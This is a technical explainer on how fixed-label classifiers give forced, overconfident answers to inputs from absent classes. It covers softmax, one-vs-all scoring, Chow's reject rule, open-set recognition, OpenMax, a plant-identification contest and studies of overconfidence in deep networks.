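# Cross-reactivity in fixed-label classifiers: what a model does when the true class of an input is absent from its output set

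## What a classifier with a fixed list of labels must do

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one of a set of classes. Its developers choose the classes before anyone uses it, and in most designs it can output only the labels for those classes. For example, a model that estimates a patient's age group from a chest X-ray might have two labels, "40s" and "60s". If the X-ray belongs to a 75-year-old, the model still outputs one of these labels, and both are wrong.

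The example comes from researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. *Decision region analysis for generalizability of artificial intelligence models* (Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024) borrows the term cross-reactivity from immunology to describe a model assigning an input to one of its classes when the input's true class is not among them. The classes a model can output are its fixed label set. A class that some inputs belong to but that is missing from this set, here people aged 70 and over, is an absent class, and the label the model gives those inputs is a forced answer. A model can give forced answers without being buggy or badly built, because they follow from the last step of its computation.

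### From scores to a label

A neural network classifier first turns the input x into a list of numbers, its features f(x). From the features it computes one raw score for each label, the logit. In the usual design the logit for label i is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant:

g_i(x) = w_i · f(x) + b_i

Logits can take any value, positive or negative. To get something that looks like a probability, the network applies the softmax function, which Katanyukul and Nakjai (2021), in *Recognition Awareness*, trace to work by Bridle in 1990:

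p_i = exp(g_i) / (exp(g_1) + exp(g_2) + … + exp(g_K))

The exponential makes every number positive, and the division makes the K numbers sum to one. The program outputs the label with the largest number, called the confidence, which people commonly read as the probability that the label is right. Because the numbers sum to one, the largest is at least 1/K, so a model with two labels has a confidence of at least 0.5 on every input, whether an X-ray or a holiday photograph.

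With two labels, developers often replace "take the larger" with a threshold t. The classifier outputs "60s" if that label's number is at least t, and "40s" otherwise. Burgon and colleagues set t for each task at the point where the false positive and false negative rates were about equal on held-out data. Moving t makes one label more common and the other less common, but it does not add a third output. The patients used to set t are all in their 40s or 60s.

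Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. Adding the same constant to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division, so the output depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 6 for "60s" and 4 for "40s" give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do logits of −4 and −6, because the difference is 2 in both cases. If a logit measures the evidence for its label, then weak evidence for both labels can produce the same output as strong evidence for both.

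Zong, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Unknowns*, attribute the high confidence of softmax classifiers on outliers to this property. They propose adding a constant to each exponential before the division. With a constant of 1, the logits 6 and 4 still give "60s" a probability of 0.88, while −4 and −6 now give it 0.50. That near-tie better reflects the weak evidence for either label, but the classifier still divides all the probability between "40s" and "60s".

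Softmax loss depends only on the differences between logits, not on their overall level, so training does not require a network to give low logits to an unfamiliar input. This complicates reading logits as evidence. The overall level may still carry information, and some detection methods rely on this, but it needs to be tested by experiment.

### What a perfect model reports

Even a perfect model has this weakness if its training data cover only the listed classes, so more data from those classes would not cure it.

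Write P(k given x) for the true probability that an input which looks like x belongs to class k, counting everyone the model might meet. Write S for the set of listed classes. Standard training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label, and this penalty is smallest when the model's outputs match the class frequencies among training examples that look like x. Every training example belongs to S. The ideal output is therefore the probability of k given x *and given that the class is on the list*:

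P(k given x and S) = P(k given x) / (sum of P(j given x) over all j in S)

The step from left to right follows from the definition of conditional probability. For a listed class k, "the class is k and is on the list" means the same as "the class is k", which gives the numerator. The denominator is the total probability that the input belongs to any listed class. The formula assumes the training set holds the listed classes in their natural proportions. If the developers balanced the classes first, the terms get different weights, but the numerator is still divided by the sum over the listed classes.

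Suppose that of all the people whose X-rays look like the 75-year-old's, 95% are 70 or older, 4.5% are in their 60s and 0.5% are in their 40s. The two listed classes have a combined probability of 0.05, so a perfect closed-list model gives "60s" a probability of 0.045 / 0.05 = 0.90 and "40s" the remaining 0.10. It outputs "60s" with 0.90 confidence, although the true probability that the patient is in their 60s is 0.045.

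The confidence is too high by a factor of 20, which is one divided by the total true probability of the listed classes. That factor is close to 1 when the input almost certainly belongs to a listed class, and it grows without limit as that total probability approaches zero. The ratio between the model's probabilities is still correct, since someone with this X-ray is nine times as likely to be in their 60s as in their 40s. The figure of 0.90 is the correct probability that the patient is in their 60s given that they are in their 40s or 60s, and a reader who ignores that condition will misinterpret it.

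Nakjai, Ponsawat and Katanyukul (2021), in *Latent Cognizance*, tested this reading of softmax on simulated data, where they could calculate the true probabilities. They drew points in a plane from four overlapping bell-shaped clusters, one per class, and withheld the middle class from training. A small network trained on the other three reached a test accuracy of 93% to 95%. They compared its outputs with the ordinary probability P(k given x) and with the probability conditional on the true class being on the list, while varying how common the withheld class was. When that class made up 10% of the population, the two probabilities were close and the network's mean squared error was small against both (0.0044 and 0.0017, respectively). When it made up 94%, the error was 0.1876 against the ordinary probability and 0.0008 against the conditional one.

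The gap is easiest to see at the centre of the withheld cluster. When the withheld class makes up 70% of the population, the published cluster positions imply that the nearest listed class has a true probability of roughly 0.05 there, but a conditional probability of about 0.8. All three listed classes are improbable at that point, and the conditional probabilities don't show this. This is a toy problem with two input dimensions, and the training and test points all came from the listed classes. It therefore confirms the formula only in regions the training data cover, and doesn't show what a large network does far from them. *Towards Open World Recognition* (2014) argues that a threshold on softmax probabilities is not enough to identify unknown classes, because normalisation keeps the probabilities from decaying with distance from known data.

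A model can be calibrated on the classes it lists and still be overconfident on inputs from other classes. Calibration means that confidence matches accuracy, so 90% of the labels given with 0.90 confidence are right. The perfect closed-list model meets this standard for patients in their 40s and 60s, since 90% of those whose X-rays look like the one above are in their 60s. A developer whose test set contains nobody of 70 or over will therefore find no miscalibration. Rescaling the outputs afterwards does not help. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one number, and the probabilities still sum to one over the same two labels. The model's confidence in its chosen label therefore cannot fall below 0.5, even for patients of 70 and over, for whom that label is always wrong.

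### A separate yes or no for each label

A one-versus-all model does not require the scores to sum to 1. It passes each logit g through the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−g)), so that each label gets a separate score between 0 and 1. *Collective Decision of One-vs-Rest Networks for Open Set Recognition* (2021) contrasts these independent decisions with softmax, which measures how likely one known class is relative to the others. All the sigmoid scores can be low at once, and a rule can then output "none". Shu, Xu and Liu (2017) built a text classifier of this kind, *DOC*. It rejects a document if every label's score falls below that label's threshold, and otherwise outputs the label with the highest score.

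Cheng, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *Unified Classification and Rejection*, showed how to turn the separate scores back into one set of probabilities. They consider K + 1 outcomes: either exactly one label gets a yes, or none does. Multiplying the yes and no scores for each outcome and rescaling the products to sum to one gives a formula that is softmax with an extra 1 in the denominator:

p_i = exp(g_i) / (1 + exp(g_1) + … + exp(g_K))

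p_none = 1 / (1 + exp(g_1) + … + exp(g_K))

This amounts to adding a label whose logit is always 0. With a fixed zero to compare against, the level of the logits starts to count, as the two pairs from before show:

| Logits for "60s" and "40s" | Softmax | Separate yes/no scores | Combined, with "none" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 4 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.998 and 0.982 | 0.879 and 0.119; none 0.002 |
| −4 and −6 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.018 and 0.002 | 0.018 and 0.002; none 0.980 |

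However, the network may never produce low logits for an absent class, because the negative examples for each label are the training examples of the other listed labels. In the age model, the "60s" score is trained to separate patients in their 60s from patients in their 40s. The signs of ageing that separate them are presumably at least as plain at 75, so the model will probably give "60s" a high score.

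With a plain sigmoid output layer, each label's "yes" region is everything on one side of a flat boundary in feature space. According to *One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition* (2020), that region can include space that no training example occupies. In *Revisiting One-vs-All Classifiers*, Padhy, Nado and colleagues (2020) trace part of the problem to the weighted sum that produces the logits, because that sum does not fall as an input moves away from the training data. They replaced this sum with the negative distance to a learned centre for each class. Combined with separate yes/no scores, this improved calibration on corrupted images, but it did poorly on standard measures of detecting unfamiliar inputs, because those inputs overlapped with familiar ones that the model had misclassified.

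Shu and colleagues describe a related failure close to the boundary. Training pushes the scores of a label's own examples far above the default threshold of 0.5 and those of other examples far below it, leaving a gap around the threshold where documents from unseen classes can score. Shu and colleagues therefore raised each label's threshold according to how tightly the scores of its own training examples cluster near 1. They measured the effect with macro-F1, an average over labels, including rejection, that rewards both finding the right documents and excluding wrong ones. On newsgroup posts covering 20 topics, with 5 in training, the change raised macro-F1 from 75.9 to 82.3. With 15 topics in training, it lowered the score slightly, from 87.4 to 86.2, because a stricter threshold also rejects documents that do belong to a label.

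Scoring each label separately also causes problems in training. Cheng and colleagues list vanishing gradients when a sigmoid saturates, far more "no" than "yes" examples for each label, and a risk of lower accuracy on the listed classes, especially when there are many.

What a system's users take "none" to mean also matters. *CheXseen* (Shi, Malhi and colleagues, 2021) gave chest X-ray models separate outputs for three diseases and for "no disease", then tested them on images with six other diseases. The models could still tell disease from no disease when one of the six occurred together with a disease they had labels for. When an unfamiliar disease appeared alone, they performed worse and tended to classify it as "no disease", so a patient with only a collapsed lung might be labelled healthy. The models could correctly give low scores to all three listed diseases, but the "no disease" label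 equated the absence of those three with the absence of any disease.

### The word and its limits

In immunology, cross-reactivity typically means that an antibody binds a molecule similar to its target. Frank's chapter *Specificity and Cross-Reactivity* (2002) defines specificity as the degree to which the immune system differentiates between antigens, the molecules that stimulate an immune response, and cross-reactivity as the extent to which different antigens appear similar to the immune system. Burgon and colleagues at the FDA cite this chapter and start from the same idea, that two classes can look alike to a model. They then narrow the term to inputs whose true class is not among the model's labels.

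The analogy holds well for partial resemblance. An antibody touches about 15 amino acids on the surface of its target, but only about 5 supply most of the binding energy, so another molecule that matches at those places may bind well however different the rest is. One binding site can even bind two unrelated targets. A classifier likewise depends on whichever features happened to separate its training classes. A 75-year-old who shares those features with patients in their 60s gets the label for that age group, as nearly all patients aged 70 and over did in the FDA test.

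The analogy with immune cross-reactivity breaks down because an immune molecule can fail to react, while a softmax classifier gives one of its labels to every input, however little the input resembles anything in training. Frank reports an estimate that each T cell receptor, a recognition molecule of the immune system, reacts with about 100,000 different peptides (short protein fragments) but has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of reacting with a randomly chosen one. Binding also varies in strength, and under stringent assay conditions only the strongest pairs remain detectable. A one-versus-all model can similarly use thresholds to reject weak matches, but a closed softmax model has no setting that lets it reject every label.

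Cross-reaction can also be useful to the host. *Why do adaptive immune responses cross-react?* gives the example of antibodies that bind several flaviviruses or several malaria species and so protect against many parasites at once. But when a classifier must choose from a list that lacks the true class, the label it gives is always wrong, even if some wrong labels do less harm than others.

### Ordinary error and population shift

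Many wrong labels are ordinary errors, made even though the correct label was available. If the age model outputs "40s" for a 65-year-old, for example, a better model might have given the right label. But no model with this label set can label the 75-year-old correctly.

Population shift is easy to confuse with cross-reactivity because the input is unfamiliar in both. Burgon, Petrick and colleagues illustrate population shift in *Predicting AI model behavior on unrepresented subgroups* with a sex classifier and a patient whose race did not occur in the training data. The patient differs from the development data, but the correct label, "female" or "male", is still on the list. Which term applies depends on the task as well as the patient. If the development data include women but nobody aged 70 or over, the same X-ray of a 70-year-old woman is a population shift for the sex classifier and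 a case of cross-reactivity for an age classifier that has no label for her age.

Whether an input's class is absent also depends on how fine the labels are. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu, 2026) gives the example of a model that learns the label "vehicle" from aeroplanes and cars and is then shown a ship. If the labels were "aeroplane" and "car", the ship's class would be absent, but "vehicle" is available and correct, so this is a population shift. In the paper's experiments, confidence was a poor guide to accuracy under this kind of shift too. On ImageNet photographs in 25 broad categories, the accuracy of one standard network (ResNet-50) fell from 91.0% on familiar subtypes to 60.7% on new ones, while its mean confidence fell only from 93.4% to 82.3%. Recalibration on familiar subtypes narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy but did not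 close it.

High confidence on an unfamiliar input is therefore not evidence that the input's class is missing from the labels. Unfamiliar inputs and missing labels also need different remedies. Training on X-rays of more women over 70 could improve the sex classifier without changing its two labels, but it cannot make the age classifier right about these patients until someone adds a label for them or allows the model to withhold one.

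## 1957 to 2016: rejecting an input instead of labelling it

A classifier with a reject option can withhold a label and leave the input to a person or another machine. The mathematics dates from 1957, when C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, was studying machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on cheques. Worn type and electrical noise made some characters hard to tell apart, and Chow worked out when such a machine should reject a character instead of labelling it. Chow returned to the rule in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Agrawala's anthology *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints both papers.

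### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong label incurs a loss of 1, a withheld label a loss of 0.2 and a right label no loss. If the most probable label has probability m, it is wrong with probability 1 − m, so giving it has an expected loss of 1 − m. Withholding it therefore has the lower expected loss when m is below 0.8.

The general rule has the same form. If an error costs W_e, a rejection W_r and a correct label W_c, the classifier should withhold the label when

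m < 1 − t, where t = (W_r − W_c) / (W_e − W_c)

Chow proved that no other rule with the same error rate rejects fewer inputs. Every input that passes the test has at most a probability t of getting a wrong label, so with the costs above, wrong labels can make up at most 20% of all inputs. The 1970 paper also shows that an engineer can calculate the error rate from the rejection rates at different thresholds, without knowing the right label of any test input. In effect, the calculation averages 1 − m over the inputs that pass.

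All this holds only if every input belongs to a listed class. Chow assumed that the prior probabilities of the listed characters add up to one, and calculated m by dividing the best character's term by the sum of the terms for all listed characters. That is reasonable for the code line of a cheque, which contains a known set of symbols. But it makes m the same conditional probability as in the age example. For the 75-year-old, m is 0.90, which is above the 0.8 threshold, so the classifier accepts the X-ray and outputs "60s".

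The rule would have withheld the label if it had used the true probability, 0.045. The ceiling on errors does not hold either. By Chow's calculation, 10% of people with such an X-ray get a wrong label, but the true figure is 95.5%.

A stricter threshold does not fix this. If the penalty for a rejection were only 0.05, the threshold would rise to 0.95. The classifier would then reject the 75-year-old's X-ray, but it would also reject the X-ray of any patient in their 60s that scored 0.90. An X-ray of another 75-year-old, with plainer signs of age, might still score 0.99 and pass.

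The proof also assumes exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds can help when a model is overconfident about one particular label, but not when the true class is missing, because they still apply to the same conditional probabilities.

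### Ambiguous inputs and distant inputs

One of Chow's examples has two classes whose measurements follow bell curves of equal width along a line. The optimal rule rejects inputs in a band around the midpoint between their averages and labels everything outside it, however far out. Far from both classes, m approaches one because its numerator makes up more and more of its denominator, even though both shrink towards zero.

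In 1993 Dubuisson and Masson distinguished two reasons to withhold a label. Ambiguity rejection is for an input that could well belong to either of two known classes, and distance rejection is for an input far from all known classes. Chow's rule performs ambiguity rejection. Engineers who monitor machinery need distance rejection, because a machine can enter an operating mode that nobody could record in advance.

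A small example in the plane shows how the two rules differ. Let class A be a round, bell-shaped cluster centred at (0, 0) and class B an identical one centred at (4, 0), both with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction and both equally common. The probability of B at a point with horizontal coordinate x is then

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(8 − 4x))

The vertical coordinate doesn't affect the comparison between A and B, because moving up or down changes the evidence for both by the same factor. With a threshold of 0.8, the ambiguity rule rejects points in the vertical strip from x = 1.65 to x = 2.35. In this example, the distance rule rejects any point more than 3 units from both centres.

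| Point | Distance from A and from B | Top probability | Ambiguity rule | Distance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 and 2 | 0.50 | rejects | accepts |
| (10, 0) | 10 and 6 | over 0.9999, for B | accepts | rejects |
| (4, 2) | 4.5 and 2 | 0.9997, for B | accepts | accepts |

The ambiguity rule rejects the point halfway between the clusters, but the distance rule accepts it because its distance from each is not unusual. At (10, 0) the classifier gives B a probability close to 1, so the ambiguity rule accepts the point. The distance rule rejects it because it lies six standard deviations from the centre of B, and almost no member of B is that far out.

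Even together, the two rules don't reject the point (4, 2). Members of an absent class that fall there are close enough to B to pass for members of B and far from the boundary with A. An example is a 75-year-old whose X-ray looks much like those of patients in their 60s.

A distance cut-off also rejects some genuine members of the known classes. At a cut-off of 3, this is about 1% of each cluster. Lowering the cut-off to 1.9 would reject the point at (4, 2), but it would also reject the midpoint and about 16% of each cluster's genuine members.

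The right response to a rejection depends on the reason for it. If the input is ambiguous, a sharper image or a human reader may settle which of the two labels is correct. A distant input may need a label that doesn't exist yet, in which case choosing more carefully between A and B would not help.

### Openness and open-space risk

Distant points are easy to see in a plane, but for photographs someone has to define "far" and decide how much of the distant space a classifier may assign to its known classes. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) was the first to define the problem formally. It describes recognition as picking out some known classes from a much larger set of unknown things. A biologist, for example, may want to find one species of fish while the camera records everything else in the water.

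Their first measure, openness, depends on how many classes appear in training, how many appear in testing and how many target classes the system has to identify.

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes))

If the age model is trained on two groups, has to identify those two, and is tested only on those two, openness is 1 − √(4/4) = 0. Adding patients aged 70 and over as a third test class raises it to 1 − √(4/5), or about 11%. With ten age groups in the test, it is 42%. The square root makes the measure grow gradually.

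Openness describes the test rather than the classifier. It does not account for how many inputs come from absent classes or how closely those classes resemble the known ones, though both matter a good deal. A test with one patient over 70 has the same openness as a test with a thousand.

The second measure applies to the classifier itself. Let f(x) be 1 wherever the classifier gives a particular label and 0 elsewhere. Let O be the open space that gets this label, meaning the part of the labelled region far from the training examples, and let S be a large ball that contains both O and the training examples of the class. The open-space risk is then

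R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

Open space risk is the share of the labelled volume that lies in open space. Scheirer and colleagues define open-set recognition as finding the classifier that minimises this risk plus a weighted measure of error on the training data. Ordinary training minimises only the error, so it does not penalise a classifier for extending a label into regions with no data.

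A linear boundary does badly on this measure because each label gets everything on its side. In the example above, the boundary is the vertical line x = 2, and B owns the whole half-plane to the right. To put a number on this, put all the training data in a ball of radius r and draw a larger ball of radius R around the same centre. If the boundary passes through the centre, the part of the labelled half that lies outside the inner ball is

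1 − (r / R)^d

where d is the number of dimensions. With R ten times r, that is 99% in two dimensions and 99.99999999% in ten. As R grows without limit the share approaches 100%, however well the boundary separates the known classes.

The proposed remedy, the 1-vs-set machine, starts from a support vector machine, which places a flat boundary in the widest gap between the training examples of a class and all the others. It adds a second, parallel plane on the far side of the class, then shifts both planes to balance training errors against open space. The label now covers the slab between the planes instead of a half-space, so a raccoon that lies beyond the dogs, on the side away from the birds and frogs, is no longer labelled a dog.

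Scheirer and colleagues put the open-space risk of a thin slab at zero because the slab's share of a ball's volume vanishes as the ball grows. Their measure compares the slab with the whole ball, whereas the formula above compares open space with the labelled region. By that formula, a slab's risk also approaches 100% in two or more dimensions. The second plane removes a great deal of space but doesn't enclose the class, so the slab extends sideways without end and nearly all of it is far from the data.

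They also explain that a reject option like Chow's is no substitute, because it is for doubt about a particular input when the probabilities are close to chance and was not meant for inputs outside the classes of interest.

### OpenMax, step by step

The last layer of a deep network has the same unlimited regions. Bendale and Boult (2015) proposed OpenMax, a replacement for softmax, in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, which they presented at a conference in 2016. OpenMax works on an already trained network and evaluates the whole list of logits, which they call the activation vector.

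"Towards Open Set Deep Networks" (2016) uses the full list of logits because the logits of related classes tend to rise together. A photograph of a hammerhead shark raises the logits for "hammerhead", "great white shark" and several whales, while the logit for "baseball" stays low. An image from an unseen class may raise the hammerhead logit without producing the rest of this pattern.

The preparation takes three steps for each class:

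1. Run the training images through the network, keep those of the class that it labels correctly, and average their activation vectors. The average is the class mean.
2. Measure the distance of each of these vectors from the class mean.
3. Take the largest distances (20 in the main experiment) and fit a Weibull distribution to them. Statisticians use this family of curves for extreme values, and here it describes how far out the most unusual genuine members of the class lie.

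The fitted curve turns a distance d into a number between 0 and 1:

W(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − τ) / λ)^κ)

The fit gives the shift τ, the scale λ and the shape κ. The fitted curve is near 0 when the distance is normal for the class and near 1 when it exceeds nearly every distance in training. Each class needs its own curve, because a distance that is ordinary for a varied class may be extreme for a uniform one.

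For a new image, OpenMax ranks the logits and revises the top α of them (10 worked best). The logit in place i is multiplied by a weight:

w_i = 1 − ((α − i) / α) × W_i(d_i)

OpenMax can reduce the top logit by up to 90% and the second by up to 80%, but it leaves the tenth unchanged. It adds up the amounts it removed and uses the sum as the logit of a new label, "unknown". It then applies softmax to all the logits, including the new one. The system rejects the image if "unknown" has the highest probability or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

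In the algorithm Bendale and Boult printed, the formula for the weight uses the exponential where W belongs, which would lower the scores of nearby images the most. Their text, however, specifies the Weibull distribution function, and *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification* (2017) restates the method with that function.

Take a network with ten labels that gives an image the logits 12 and 4 and eight zeros. Softmax puts the top label at 0.9996. Suppose the image is far from the mean of the second class, so that W is 1 there and the second logit falls from 4 to 0.8. The outcome now depends on the value of W for the top class:

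- If W is 0.05, the top logit falls only to 11.46 and "unknown" gets 3.74. The label keeps a probability of 0.999.
- At 0.5, the top logit falls to 6.6 and "unknown" gets 8.6. The probability of "unknown" is then 0.88.
- At 1, the top logit falls to 1.2 and "unknown" gets 14, which is practically all the probability.

OpenMax's arithmetic relies on the leading logits being positive. If a logit is −4, multiplying it by a weight below one raises it towards zero, so the amount subtracted is negative. Applied as written, the formula would then make "unknown" less likely the further the image lay from the known classes.

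Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, a network with 1,000 ImageNet labels. They used 50,000 images of those classes, 15,000 from 360 categories that the ImageNet contest had dropped before 2012, and 15,000 "fooling" images, which are synthetic patterns that people cannot recognise but a network labels with near certainty. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than softmax with its best threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points, and 9,847 more than the plain network. These totals combine results on photographs of unseen classes with results on fooling images, which OpenMax was particularly good at rejecting. By the formula above, the 360 extra categories give an openness of only about 8%.

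"Towards Open Set Deep Networks" proves that OpenMax limits open-space risk, but the proof measures distance between activation vectors, not between images. If the network gives an image from an absent class nearly the same logits as a known class, the image's activation vector lies close to that class's mean and the image gets its label. The paper acknowledges that the system is unlikely to reject classes that are only fine-grained variants of known ones, such as another kind of shark, which is why it also keeps a threshold on probability. The age model would be a hard case for OpenMax also because it has only two labels, so its activation vector has two entries and there is hardly any pattern of related classes to check.

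Bendale and Boult recommend choosing the settings by searching for the best values on training images plus a sample of images from outside the label set. Fitting the Weibull curve to more than 20 distances made the system reject more of the unseen and fooling images, but lowered its accuracy on the known classes.

Unseen classes that resemble known ones are still difficult to reject. In *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification*, Bakhtiarvand, Boult and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer scores on brain recordings of seizure types missing from training. The best score reached a mean AUROC of 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

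### The LifeCLEF 2016 plant contest

In 2016 the organisers of LifeCLEF, an annual plant-identification contest, tested the problem on pictures submitted by users of Pl@ntNet, a phone application that identifies plants. *Plant identification in an open-world (LifeCLEF 2016)* (Goëau, Bonnet and Joly, 2025) reports that teams trained their systems on 113,205 pictures of 1,000 species from Western Europe. Of the 8,000 test pictures, 4,633 showed one of those species.

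The other 3,367 pictures, 42% of the test, had no correct label on the list. Botanists had tagged 1,821 of these with categories such as mushrooms, animals, food, hands, artificial plants and garden roses. The remaining 1,546 showed plants from outside the Western European flora. The organisers chose foreign species partly to avoid any that closely resembled the 1,000 in training. This makes the labels more trustworthy but removes many of the similar species that are hardest to reject.

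The teams knew that many test pictures would belong to none of the species. They had to give each prediction a confidence between 0 and 1. For each species, the organisers took the pictures that a system had assigned to it, ranked them by confidence and calculated average precision, which is high when the right pictures come before the wrong ones. The final score was the mean over all species. The organisers calculated it on the full test and again without the pictures that belonged to none of the species.

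Eight teams submitted 29 sets of predictions. These are the results of the winning system and of three teams that entered versions with and without rejection:

| Team and method of rejection | Score with unknown pictures | Score without them |
|---|---|---|
| Bluefield, a threshold for each species | 0.742 | 0.827 |
| Sabanci, a separate plant detector | 0.738 | 0.806 |
| Sabanci, none | 0.736 | 0.807 |
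| Floristic, a threshold for each species | 0.611 | 0.681 |
| Floristic, none | 0.619 | 0.694 |
| QUT, one threshold | 0.367 | 0.378 |
| QUT, none | 0.629 | 0.696 |

The unknown pictures lowered the winner's score by 0.085, about a tenth, and lowered the scores of most other strong systems by a similar amount. Rejection barely helped. Sabanci trained an extra network to separate 70,000 plant pictures from 70,000 general photographs, which raised its score by 0.002. The gain was larger, from 0.683 to 0.704, on the 26 invasive species that the organisers particularly wanted to monitor. QUT's threshold nearly closed the gap between the two columns, but only by discarding a large share of the correct labels.

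The scoring explains part of this. A forced answer barely lowers average precision if its confidence is low enough to rank it at the bottom. Removing the lowest-ranked answers with a simple threshold can discard correct ones and seldom improves the order of the rest, so it could do little to raise the score. But a low rank among other people's pictures doesn't help someone who photographs a mushroom and gets the name of a flower. A modest drop in average precision therefore doesn't mean that the systems could detect when to withhold a label.

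Goëau and colleagues expected real searches to contain a larger share of unknown pictures than their test did, so they removed more and more pictures of known species and scored the systems again. When only a quarter of the pictures showed a known species, no system scored above 0.45, compared with 0.83 for the best system when there were no unknown pictures. Some of that fall is arithmetic, because the same forced answers to unknown pictures are now scored alongside far fewer right answers. The 0.45 figure is also rough, because it is based on only about 1,100 pictures of known species, or roughly one per species.

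The best method also changed with the share of unknown pictures. Sabanci's plant detector was the most useful at moderate shares but less useful at higher ones. Another team, LIIR KUL, entered one system with several thresholds. Its strictest threshold, 0.25, scored lower than 0.15 on the official test (0.669 against 0.703) but did better when unknown pictures dominated. A developer would therefore have to know roughly how common the absent classes will be before choosing a threshold, and a training set of 1,000 known species does not provide that information. The organisers concluded that the systems still produced too many false identifications for biologists to accept their output in international biodiversity databases.

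## 2015 to 2019: deep networks give confident labels to unseen classes

A confidence threshold like those in the plant contest helps only if a network gives unfamiliar inputs lower confidence than familiar ones. Ideally, a network given an input unlike any of its classes would spread probability evenly over its labels. Between 2015 and 2019, researchers tested how close real networks come to this, using noise, synthetic patterns and pictures of classes left out of training.

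### Unrecognisable images with near-certain labels

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images that a network would label with high confidence. They presented the results at a conference in 2015. They had hoped the images would be recognisable. They used LeNet, a small network trained on MNIST handwritten digits, and AlexNet with its 1,000 ImageNet labels.

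The search imitated evolution. A program changed an image at random and ran it through the network. If the new image raised a label's probability above the previous best, the program kept it for that label. In one version of the search, the program changed pixels separately, which produced images like television static. In the other, it changed a formula that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which produced regular patterns with stripes and repeated shapes.

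For every digit, both versions soon produced images that LeNet labeled with 99.99% confidence but that looked nothing like digits. AlexNet was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across its labels was 21.59%, although 45 labels had an image with at least 99%. Regular patterns reached a median of 88.11% in 5,000 generations, about the same as natural photographs. When the outputs of three different networks were averaged, the search still found images with at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 labels.

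Many of the patterns contained some feature of the class they were labeled as. The "baseball" image, for instance, had red stitching on a white background. Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation is open space, the part of a label's region that is far from every training image. An image there can still get high confidence if it is far from the region's boundary.

These images came from a deliberate search, so we can't use them to estimate how often such images would occur by chance. But a network can also assign high confidence to inputs that nobody searched for. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) reports that a network given random noise made errors on 98.35% of the inputs, with an average confidence of 92.8% in those errors.

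Nguyen and colleagues also tried to fix this by adding a "fooling images" label and retraining. LeNet did not improve even after 15 rounds, by which point a quarter of its training images carried the new label. In each round, the search found new images that LeNet called digits with 99.99% confidence. For AlexNet, one round cut the median confidence on newly evolved patterns from 88.1% to 11.7%. However, the retrained AlexNet gave the new label to 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made with the same kind of formula. It had apparently learned to recognise the image generator's style, which is easier to distinguish from photographs than from handwritten digits.

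### The top softmax score as a detector

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), Hendrycks and Gimpel asked whether networks are at least less confident on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. They left the networks unchanged and used the largest softmax probability as the confidence score. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), they coined the term "out-of-distribution detection" for flagging inputs that differ from the training data, whether or not the output set includes their class.

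Some of their results, with the average confidence on the unfamiliar inputs beside the AUROC:

| Training classes | Unfamiliar inputs | Average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Random noise | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Handwritten digits | Printed characters | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 10 kinds of animal and vehicle (CIFAR-10) | Photographs of scenes | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| 40 news subjects | 12 other news subjects | 0.47 | 0.95 |
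| 15 newsgroup subjects | 5 other newsgroup subjects | 0.65 | 0.75 |

In the first row, the network gave random noise an average confidence of 0.91, which is far too high as a probability. Confidence still separated noise from digits fairly well as measured by AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. If every real digit scored 0.99 and every noise image 0.91, the AUROC would be 1, and a threshold of 0.95 would separate them completely. Chow's rule, which uses the confidence as the probability that the label is right, would accept all the noise at its threshold of 0.8.

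A developer can set a threshold on the ranking using only familiar inputs. For example, if the threshold is the score that 95% of them exceed, the system will wrongly reject about 5% of familiar inputs. How many unfamiliar inputs it catches depends on what they are, as the table shows. AUROC is lowest for the newsgroup subjects, where the absent classes come from the same collection as the known ones. But it is 0.95 for the news subjects, which also share a source, so a common source does not always make detection hard.

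### Why confidence rises far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for a large family of networks the problem is built into the architecture. A ReLU is a unit that passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The proof follows what happens when someone multiplies an input x by a growing number α:

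1. Each ReLU is either passing its number on or outputting zero. While this on/off pattern stays the same, every logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. There are finitely many patterns, so the network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear on each.
2. As α grows, the input moves outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so a line that leaves one cannot enter it again. It must therefore reach a last region and stay there.
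3. In that region the logit for label i is α(v_i · x) + a_i, where v_i and a_i are fixed. The gap between the label k with the largest v_k · x and any other label j is α(v_k − v_j) · x + (a_k − a_j), which grows without limit.
4. The confidence in label k equals 1 / (1 + the sum of exp(−gap) over the other labels). As the gaps grow, every term in the sum shrinks to zero and the confidence tends to 1.

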